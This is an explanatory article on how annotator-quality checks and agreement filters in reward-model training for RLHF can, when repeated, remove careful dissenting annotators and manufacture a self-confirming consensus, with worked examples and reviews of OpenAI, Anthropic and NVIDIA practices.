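# Annotator Filtering and Feedback Loops in Reward-Model Training

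## What is a reward model, and how are its annotators checked?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses and is trained to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. Developers use it to train chatbots because people could not grade every response that training produces. The reward model's own training data are comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some annotators make mistakes and some do not try, so developers often check their work and remove labels or annotators that seem unreliable. Disagreement with other annotators is a common but sometimes misleading sign of unreliability.

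*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a real prompt that divided annotators, in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other lists some methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten annotators read both responses carefully, and that seven prefer the first and three the second. Each of the three agrees with 2 of the other 9 annotators (22%), and each of the seven agrees with 6 (67%). A developer who ranks annotators by agreement removes one of the three and refits the reward model on the labels of the remaining nine. Support for the first response in the data rises from 70% to 78%. The two remaining dissenters now each agree with only 1 of the other 8 annotators (12.5%), so they look less reliable even though neither has changed an answer. A real filter would average over many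 comparisons, most of them less divisive, but the same arithmetic applies to the divisive ones.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank a language model's outputs. Second, where several annotators have judged the same output, the developers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developers fit a reward model to the result. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, so that its outputs score higher.

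Developers can repeat these steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, note that they could keep collecting comparisons on the newest model and retraining. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that commercial vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and that buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Developers can therefore filter and refit more than once, though this does not establish that any developer uses the same filter repeatedly.

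Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

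Training needs a number that says how badly the scores fit the labels. For one comparison this number, the loss, is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected),

with the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the response that the annotator chose already has much the higher score, and large when it has the lower one. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

If the model could freely set the score difference for the pet question's pair of responses, the average loss would be lowest when the predicted probability equals the majority's share of the labels, here 0.70. This corresponds to a score difference of log(7/3), about 0.85. Each of the seven majority labels then has a loss of 0.36 and each of the three dissenting labels a loss of 1.20, for an average of 0.61. After the developer removes one dissenter, the best-fitting probability is 0.78, the score difference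 is 1.25 and the average loss is 0.53. Developers watch this loss during training, so the model appears to have improved, but the loss fell only because a label was removed.

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every prompt, so it cannot set each score difference freely, and it may represent a split among annotators even less faithfully than a model that could. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on every individual label. In both cases, the scores of the two responses differed about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The scores can therefore fail to reflect disagreement even before any filtering.

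### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree, even when developers have hired and trained them for the job. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% and 24% of comparisons in the two datasets they examined.

Some of these labels are plainly bad. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) includes a comparison from a widely used Anthropic dataset in which the prompt asks how to study for a test efficiently, and "That's a tough one" is labeled better than a paragraph of sensible advice. A reward model fitted to enough labels like that will give high scores to useless answers, so the labels are worth checking.

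Annotators disagree for three reasons, which call for different treatment. The first is carelessness. A tired annotator skims, and a spam annotator answers without doing the task, either at random or in a fixed pattern such as always choosing the left-hand response. The second is mistakes about checkable facts. An annotator may read with care but pick the response with the wrong date or the faulty proof, and someone could show her the error. The third is a difference in values, which would remain even if every annotator were careful and had the facts right. A comparison on which careful annotators differ for this reason is a contested comparison. A spam annotator's labels can be deleted without losing anything useful, but deleting one side of a contested comparison changes whose preferences the reward model predicts.

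Researchers distinguish error from opinion in several ways. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" for disagreement from annotators' beliefs and experience. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both be right.

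Zhang and colleagues read samples of comparisons that divided annotators and concluded that individual taste or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75% of them. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the cases from one dataset and 24% from the other. These figures are estimates, since the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the text, and one case could have several causes. "Values" is also a very loose term for these differences in taste and interpretation. The most frequent cause was the length of the response, at 38% and 44%, while disputes over refusing on safety grounds made up 16% in one dataset and none in the other.

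These three sources of disagreement are not the only ones. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. They include ambiguous instructions and items that contain too little information to settle the answer. Either can make careful annotators disagree even when they share the same values. The remedy is then to rewrite the instructions or drop the item, but the paper cites annotation managers who mistook low agreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

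### What each check compares

Six checks are in use, and they differ in the standard against which they hold an annotator's answer.

| Check | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Gold question | An answer that experts or developers fixed in advance |
| Attention check | An answer obvious to anyone who reads the item |
| Agreement with other annotators | Their answers to the same item, one by one or as a majority vote |
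| Agreement with the developers | The developers' own choices |
| Agreement with a model | The response that a reward model or chatbot rates higher |
| Self-consistency | The annotator's own earlier answer to the same item |

A developer computes a reliability score from one or more of these, and a filter uses that score to rank annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists possible responses to low scores: retraining the annotators, removing them, or sending their batches back for new labels.

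Gold questions work well where a right answer exists. If the developers write one about a contested comparison, it tests whether annotators agree with them. A company may also want that agreement for its own sake and test for it openly.

Attention checks catch only carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were. An attentive person would notice that some pairs were identical, but software could too. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the quality checks in 6,000 trials. Detection may be keeping up, however. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test in which a checker from the survey platform Prolific identified all 125 surveys that AI completed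 and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. A Prolific employee led that test. Both results concern surveys, so it is uncertain how far they apply to paid comparison work.

Dataset builders can use agreement between annotators to filter individual labels as well as the annotators themselves. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on which output was better.

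To measure agreement with a model, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders and averaged their scores. The average favored the response that the human had rejected on about 25% of the comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels. The example about studying for a test is one of these comparisons. In a case like that one, a large negative score, meaning a strong preference for the rejected response, is good evidence that the annotator made a mistake, but a minority opinion on a contested comparison could also produce a negative score.

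An annotator's self-consistency can be checked without a second annotator, by having the same person rate the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated one exchange, a "Hello" with a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Few teams run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which 56 reported a repeat measurement. Yet repeat ratings can separate carelessness from differences of opinion, which agreement between annotators cannot do. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, while agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was low (0.329 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect). A one-point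 margin is generous on that scale, but people answering at random would not have stayed within it.

The check will miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, that annotator will be perfectly consistent. The check can also favor some opinions over others. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This was a single pass over existing ratings, and whether such filtering produces a better reward model remains an open question.

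### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates reliability, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, because some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

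Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comparisons. Both choose response A on 60 and both choose B on 15, so Pₒ = 0.75. The first annotator chooses A 75 times in total and the second 70 times. By chance they would both choose A with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both choose B with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so Pₑ = 0.60. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. If each had chosen A half the time, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

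Correcting for chance agreement handles a spam annotator who always clicks on the left. If the interface shuffles the responses, this annotator agrees with a careful colleague about 50% of the time, and kappa is zero. Kappa for real preference data is not very far above zero. Zhang and colleagues report values of 0.268 and 0.389 for their two datasets, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

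Neither measure distinguishes a poor annotator from a dissenting one. On the pet question, someone who flips a coin will agree with half of their colleagues on average, while the careful dissenter agrees with 22%, so the coin-flipper ranks higher if only contested comparisons count. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, because annotators can misread the instructions in the same way. Coyne argues that agreement makes most sense as a test where annotators have some standard to converge on, such as a fact or the developers' policy.

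### Which checks can feed back

A filtering round is one cycle of scoring the annotators or labels, removing the lowest-scoring ones and refitting the reward model on the rest. The effect of a second round depends on where the standard of comparison comes from. Gold answers fixed in advance, answers to attention checks, the developers' own choices and an annotator's earlier answers all stay the same no matter who leaves the pool. Checks against these standards may be biased from the start, but the remaining annotators keep their scores. If the developer keeps removing the lowest tenth, the first round's scores determine the order in which annotators leave.

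A feedback loop can arise when the standard is computed from the retained labels. Agreement with the other annotators is a clear example. On the pet question, the first removal cut the remaining dissenters' score from 22% to 12.5%. The same happens with a reward model refitted on the retained labels. One removal raised the loss on a dissenting label from 1.20 to 1.50, so a filter that discards the labels with the highest loss would be more likely to discard the next dissenting label.

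An agreement filter is any rule that removes annotators or labels for disagreeing with other annotators, with the developers or with a model. Its standard may thus be fixed or changing, and you cannot always tell which from the name of the check. Harvey and colleagues note that many teams treat the majority answer as the truth. If a team builds a gold question that way and rebuilds it after each removal, the standard changes with the pool of annotators. A chatbot from another company is a fixed standard because nobody retrains it on the retained labels.

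## Whom do developers exclude, and what are annotators for?

Developers publish little about how they choose annotators. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Detailed rules for choosing annotators are available from OpenAI and Anthropic papers of 2020 to 2022 and from datasets that NVIDIA released in 2024 and 2025. The leading laboratories may work quite differently now.

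*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening annotators: agreement with each other and with experts. OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers, NVIDIA and its vendor filtered for agreement between annotators, and Anthropic, at least in 2022, did neither.

### OpenAI: agreement with the researchers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted annotators who would notice sensitive or harmful content, so Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates four tests. Candidates flagged texts as sensitive or not and ranked several responses to the same prompt, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, they said for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers made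 the final choice by judgment because this last question has no right answer.

A careful candidate could therefore lose the job for disagreeing with the researchers. They acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Their labels are a fixed standard, so the screening alone cannot produce a feedback loop. The screening also did not produce an unusually unanimous team. Annotators who passed the test agreed with each other somewhat less often (72.6%) than those who never took it (77.3%).

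*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, directly tested how filtering affects a reward model trained on comparisons of summaries. The team kept annotators who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and fired the lowest performers as the project went on. Filtering the data further mostly did harm. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement did not help either. The paper reports these results only briefly, so the size of the effects is uncertain, and some of the worst annotators had probably already been removed.

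The researchers were an unreliable standard themselves. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with each other 73% of the time, while annotators agreed with them 77% of the time (the margins of error overlap). The average researcher would have been a borderline candidate under InstructGPT's later cutoff of 75%, although the two tasks differ. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95% without anyone being excluded. The discussion may have exposed mistakes, or some researchers may have given way to others.

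### Anthropic: good writing

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with an AI would also be good judges of its answers. Roughly 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had supplied about 80% of the data. The team reviewed its most prolific workers and kept working with those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated. It banned a few workers for "very low-quality data" but did not filter anyone out for disagreeing. The team hoped that a diverse dataset would be about as useful, for the effort involved, as a smaller, more strictly checked one.

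When the team measured agreement afterwards, annotators and researchers picked the same response only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the largest reward model trained on such labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is probably because the model learns from many people at once, so their scattered errors partly cancel, though errors that most of them share would not. The difference was small and based on only about 320 comparisons, but it suggests that a reward model can come closer to the developers' judgment than its own training labels do, even without an agreement filter.

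Anthropic's method still selects people, because checking their prose favors fluent and probably well-educated writers, whose opinions may not be typical. Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, which removes close calls.

### NVIDIA: the three closest answers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built the *HelpSteer2* dataset with about 1,000 annotators in the United States, recruited through the vendor Scale AI. Annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, rather than picking the better one. Three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. The vendor also deleted the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who consistently had low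 agreement with the others. Finally, the team dropped every prompt for which the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples. Altogether, the vendor and the team discarded about half of all annotations.

Agreement rose a great deal. The kappa values in the table give partial credit for near misses.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Kappa at first | After clearer guidelines, reviews and filtering | After the last step |
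|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

The last column shows agreement in the finished dataset, after the team dropped the samples with the widest disagreement about helpfulness, the only attribute it filtered on. Some rise in agreement was almost inevitable. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are barely correlated with it. If careless work had caused the wide gaps, dropping those samples should have raised agreement on every attribute. This step seems mostly to have removed responses whose helpfulness was hard to judge or open to dispute.

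The earlier rise for helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret. Kappa rose substantially on all five attributes, as one would expect if the annotators' work had improved. Between the two measurements, the team had clarified the guidelines for edge cases, such as rating helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But by the second measurement the team and the vendor had also removed outlying ratings and low-agreement annotators, and these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

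*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up dataset, shows the effect of selection alone on agreement. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Kappa for their raw answers was 0.489. The team then kept the three closest answers to each pair and dropped the pairs where even those spanned more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose three remaining answers had an average that rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. No annotator had changed an answer between these measurements, but the team took the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

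*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to a larger project with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The team excluded pairs with a wide remaining gap from the dataset, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Outsiders therefore cannot examine those pairs to see which reason applied. Pairs with an average near zero are in the public release, but the team did not train its reward models on them. Kappa for the released data was 0.890, which the team credits to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering.

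All of this filtering took place before the reward models were trained, so the NVIDIA figures don't show what happens when filtering is repeated. But the vendor's rule against low-agreement annotators uses a standard that changes with the pool, so it could create a feedback loop if a developer applied it repeatedly.

### Unanimous coin flips

Suppose five people flip coins to choose between two responses, and a developer keeps the three answers that agree most. At least three coins must land the same way, so the retained answers are always unanimous. Over many comparisons, raw agreement will be about 50% and kappa about 0 among all five people, but raw agreement will be 100% and kappa 1 among the retained answers. Kappa's correction for chance assumes independent answers, and answers selected because they match are not independent. With four people, the three retained answers are unanimous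 62.5% of the time. With three people, there is nothing to select, and the answers are unanimous 25% of the time.

NVIDIA's comparison scale has six options and no zero, so, as with a two-option scale, at least three of any five answers favor the same response. Those three answers are never more than 2 points apart. A pair with five usable answers therefore cannot fail the test for wide disagreement, however much the annotators disagree. If five people picked among the six options at random, the closest three answers would have a kappa between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on whether the step from −1 to +1 counts as one point or two. The published figures are in the same range.

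The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's annotators were not answering at random. It is a more useful measure of their quality than the final kappa near 0.9, because the procedure would produce a similar final figure with bad annotators.

On a contested comparison, the same procedure hides a real split. Suppose that 70% of all careful annotators on the pet question prefer the response that rejects physical discipline. Five of them answer, and the developer keeps three who agree. The probability that at least three of the five prefer the rejection is 84%, so the three who are kept will favor it 84% of the time. If a developer treats many comparisons with this split in the same way, the data will show 84% support instead of 70%, and apparently complete agreement on every comparison. The best-fitting score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.64. An ordinary majority vote among the five would pick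 the same winners, but a developer who takes a vote can also keep the count, and a 3–2 result shows that the comparison is contested. The filter removes that information by discarding the two dissenting answers.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether losing a dissenting answer matters depends on why the developers asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers often confuse them.

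Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot judge every case themselves. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, so it is justified to remove an annotator who often departs from their judgment, even a careful one. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, though its question about which cultural groups a candidate understands fits badly, because the designers may lack that knowledge themselves. Disagreement with other annotators is a weaker reason for removal, because most of them may have misunderstood the designers. If a company's policy was to answer the pet question in full but most annotators preferred a refusal, an agreement filter would remove the people who had understood the policy.

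Annotators may be providing evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the correct dose of a medication. Agreement is then a reasonable check, and a developer is justified in removing someone who keeps getting the facts wrong. But one pharmacist among nine laypeople could be right about difficult doses and still have a low agreement score. Coyne adds that people exposed to a harm can sometimes recognize it when others would not, so a varied group of annotators is valuable even if harmfulness is objective.

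The designers may instead want evidence of what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a certain word offensive. Removing dissenters is then a mistake, as it would be for a pollster to discard replies from supporters of the smaller party. Coyne advises against using either agreement checks or the designers' own gold labels for this purpose. Developers should also record the share of annotators on each side, because they are trying to measure how opinion is divided.

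Annotators with authority settle the question as representatives of the public, rather than only informing the designers. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the company agrees to follow their decisions. Removing a member for dissenting undoes the representation that gives the group its authority. The members' discretion is limited, since a decision about what counts as harmful must still be a reasonable view of harm. Developers can remove spam annotators under any of these arrangements, but they should identify spam by some means other than disagreement.

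Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work as treating annotators as a source of evidence. Choosing people for the quality of their conversations makes sense for getting good judgment about difficult questions, but less sense for learning what the public thinks, because a small group of gifted writers is a poor sample of the public.

One project will usually need several roles. In Coyne's examples, designers may choose the assistant's tone, annotators supply evidence about drug doses and offensiveness, and a representative group decides whether the assistant should take a stand on a political controversy. A single reliability score averages over all of these. An annotator might deserve removal for wrong answers about doses but not for unpopular answers about offensive language, and the average would not show which kind of answer had lowered the score.

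People can also disagree about which role fits a question. A company might say that the pet question is a matter of its own policy, and a critic might answer that a product with so many users should follow public opinion. Coyne notes that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks and that extension makes clear who is responsible for the results, but also that extension gives a few designers power over decisions that affect many people. An agreement filter cannot settle that dispute, and a developer who applies one to every comparison has in effect ruled out treating annotators as representatives.

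### How good is the case for agreement filters?

The best argument for filtering out outlying ratings is that most disagreements in a typical dataset are not about values. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlates with correctness at 0.94, and Wang, Dong and colleagues describe the attributes as mostly objective. If so, an outlying rating is often a mistake, and comparing annotators with each other catches it without the expense of writing gold questions. The team set the limit on disagreement at 2 points partly because people can differ in taste over a response without having misunderstood the task.

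The team trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on several datasets and tested each resulting reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons with the better response fixed in advance. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for the volunteer-built Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% for Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had only one annotator per response.

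The filter may not have caused these large differences. HelpSteer2 also used different prompts from the original HelpSteer and responses from stronger models, and the comparison does not include an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. RewardBench also suits an agreement filter, because many of its items contrast correct with incorrect code or mathematics, or refusal with compliance on unsafe requests, and an annotator who disagrees with the others on such items is usually wrong. The filtered dataset had no lead on a separately reported group of older test sets, which consist largely of ordinary human preferences. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 66.5% there, slightly below the models trained on Anthropic's data (68.8%), the original HelpSteer (67.7%) and Open Assistant (66.7%). Anthropic's data had an advantage because some of those test items come from Anthropic, but the other two datasets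 did not.

Agreement does carry some information about an outside standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common of three annotators' labels agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels. This is a good argument for asking several people but a weaker one for removing anyone, since a vote keeps all the annotators in the pool, and the same team gained nothing by excluding those with low agreement.

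Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) take a much harsher view in *The Consensus Trap*. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels, and that people then mistake the agreement for quality. They especially object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors", like thermometers that all measure one temperature with some error. On that assumption, every difference between annotators is an error to correct, so the results cannot show differences in values.

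The coin flips and the jump from 0.489 to 0.843 in HelpSteer2-Preference support the claim that selection can artificially raise agreement. But "require" is too strong, because clearer guidelines probably account for part of the improvement in HelpSteer2, and OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement through discussion. The review also covers annotation of all kinds and does not test how an agreement filter affects a reward model.

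Munir and colleagues also describe a pressure that could create agreement without the developer removing anyone. Paid annotators who fear losing their income may try to guess what the customer wants instead of giving their own opinion. If annotators learn that they lose work by disagreeing, those with minority views can stay in the pool by predicting the majority's answer. Their reliability scores would go up, and the developer would have no record of their disagreement.

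## How does repeated filtering produce a consensus?

A developer who repeats the filtering round runs a loop. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels of every annotator in the pool.
2. Score each annotator by the share of comparisons on which they chose the response that the model scores higher.
3. Remove every annotator whose score falls below a threshold.
4. Refit the model on the remaining labels and go back to step 2. Stop once a refitted model removes nobody.

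A developer can also skip step 1 and start from a seed model, meaning one trained earlier on other data.

The loop has reached a fixed point when every remaining annotator scores above the threshold and refitting on their labels gives the same model, so another round changes nothing. With a threshold, the loop must eventually reach a fixed point because the pool can only shrink. Reaching one is not evidence that the remaining annotators are right. If their agreement is high because those who disagreed were removed, the fixed point is a self-confirming consensus.

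Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, studied a similar loop that selects training samples instead of people. The loop keeps a fixed share of the samples, those with the lowest loss under the current model, then retrains on them and selects again. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Digits made up 78% of the selected images after one round and 97% after five. The researchers counted the clothing pictures as bad data only because they wanted digits, but the procedure used no information about that preference and kept the images the model already fitted best.

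### Two groups of careful annotators

This hypothetical example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A pool of 100 annotators has 60 in group A and 40 in group B. Each annotator is careful, picking the response their own group prefers 90% of the time and making a mistake the other 10%. The groups prefer the same response on 70% of comparisons, and the other 30% are contested. Everyone labels enough comparisons for random variation to average out, and the reward model can set each score difference freely.

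On a contested comparison, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of labels favor A's response, so the fitted model scores that response higher. An A annotator agrees with the model 90% of the time. A B annotator agrees on 90% of the shared comparisons but only 10% of the contested ones, or 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% overall.

Someone who clicks at random scores 0.50, so the filter ranks the B annotators above spam. But an A annotator who gets only 70% of comparisons right scores 0.70, which is higher than every careful B annotator, despite making three times as many mistakes.

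Now suppose that the developer removes the ten lowest-scoring annotators in each round. For four rounds, all ten come from group B.

| Annotators removed so far | Contested labels favoring A | Learned score difference | Average agreement with the model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
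| 40 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

In this version a B annotator's score stays at 0.66 throughout. The score depends only on which response the model ranks first, and on contested comparisons that was A's response from the start, so the first scoring already determined who would be removed. A score based on loss or on agreement with the other annotators does get worse for dissenters as the pool shrinks, as on the pet question. A B annotator's average loss rises from 0.48 at the start to 0.65 when only ten members of B are left, while an A annotator's falls from 0.40 to 0.34. Agreement with the other annotators rises from 74% to 79% for A annotators and falls from 70% to 65% for B annotators. Even the ranking-based score can change where opinion is nearly even, because a few removals can then reverse which response the model ranks first.

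### Why every quality measure improves

No annotator in the table's project has become more accurate, but the usual measures have improved. Agreement with the model is up and the loss is down. Two randomly chosen annotators now give the same answer 82% of the time instead of 73%, and kappa has risen from 0.45 to 0.64, assuming the interface shuffles the responses.

All of these measures are averages over the retained labels, so group B's weight in each one falls as the group shrinks and reaches zero once the group is gone. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in services whose users leave when the predictions serve them badly. Overall accuracy in such a service can improve as a badly served group shrinks, even if accuracy for that group is getting worse.

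A developer can build this effect into the filter itself. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), which presents a Dutch dataset for detecting partisan news, had no gold questions, so it scored annotators by how often they supplied useful text to support their ratings. This is a sensible check on effort that does not depend on agreement. But the paper chose the cutoff according to how much agreement would remain after the removals, which can favor removing dissenters even if they are careful. It filtered a finished dataset, so it is not an example of the full feedback loop.

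The filter in the example removes the evidence that annotators disagreed, without changing which response wins. On the shared comparisons, 90% of labels favor the same response throughout, which gives a score difference of 2.20. On the contested comparisons, the difference starts at 0.32 and rises to 2.20. Reinforcement learning would then push a chatbot toward A's side of a dispute as strongly as toward something everybody wants.

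Filtering may remove less of this information from real reward models, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward scores barely reflect disputes even without a filter. But a developer who had kept all the labels could have trained a different kind of model on them.

### The score of a careful dissenter

The 0.66 in the example comes from a general formula. Let a be an annotator's accuracy by the standards of their own view, and c the share of comparisons on which that view conflicts with the model. The annotator agrees with the model at rate a on the other comparisons. On the conflicting ones they agree only when they slip, at rate 1 − a. The score is therefore

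(1 − c)a + c(1 − a) = a − c(2a − 1).

With a threshold t, the filter removes the annotator once c exceeds (a − t) / (2a − 1). For a = 0.9 and t = 0.70, the limit is 0.25, so the filter removes group B, which has c = 0.30. At the same threshold, the limit is 0.17 for a less careful dissenter with a = 0.8, and 0.30 for one who makes no mistakes (a = 1). If c is 0.5, the score is 0.50 regardless of a, the same as for random clicking. If c is above 0.5, more careful annotators get lower scores.

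A contested share of 30% lies between the two shares of diverging comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found, 39% and 24%. Only the first is above the limit of 25%, and both include some errors. Counting only comparisons in which annotators on both sides had a strong preference gives shares of 11% and 15%. At those levels, a careful B annotator would score 0.81 or 0.78 and stay in the pool.

The formula also depends on the same people repeatedly disagreeing with the model. Someone who likes long answers may share the majority's taste in formatting, and if most people's preferences are mixed in this way, hardly anyone's personal c will reach 0.25. Opposition may be more consistent on some subjects. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) note in *Dealing with Disagreements* that one annotator's decisions about different items are often correlated, and they cite earlier work in which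 feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. A project that collects mostly comparisons about offensive language could therefore lose a whole group of annotators who would easily survive the same threshold in a general dataset.

### Two fixed points

With a threshold of 0.70 and a model fitted to the full pool, the loop removes all 40 members of B in the first round. It then stops, because the 60 members of A each score 0.90 and refitting on their labels changes nothing.

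If the developer instead starts from a seed model that favors B on contested comparisons, the scores are reversed, with B annotators getting 0.90 and A annotators 0.66. The first round removes all 60 members of A, who were the majority. Of the contested labels that remain, 90% favor B, so the refitted model also favors B and no remaining annotator falls below the threshold. This outcome is as stable as the other fixed point and has the same agreement, loss and kappa, so the developer could not use these metrics to determine which group had been larger.

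A seed model could plausibly have a leaning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on identical data differ in their values depending on the language model they are built on. The paper does not test filtering, but it gives a reason why two developers with the same annotators might start with seed models that lean in different directions.

The outcome also depends on how many people the developer removes per round. If the seed again favors B but the developer removes only the ten lowest-scoring annotators each round, the first round removes ten members of A, and the developer refits the model on labels from the remaining 50 A and 40 B annotators. Now 54% of the contested labels favor A, so the refitted model does too, and the next rounds remove members of B instead. In this example, the seed's preference wins only if the first round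 removes more than 20 people. This assumes that the developer refits the model entirely on the labels. A model merely adjusted from the seed may keep some of the seed's preference.

Mathematical work on related loops confirms that the starting point can decide the outcome. Shen and Sanghavi analyzed data that mix several groups, each following a different linear rule. If the filtering procedure keeps a smaller share of the data than one group supplies, and starts close enough to that group's rule, it moves toward it. With groups of 60% and 40%, a procedure that kept less than 40% of the data could end at either group's rule, depending on where it started. The theorem covers linear regression on single samples, so it supports the mechanism but not the numbers in the annotator example.

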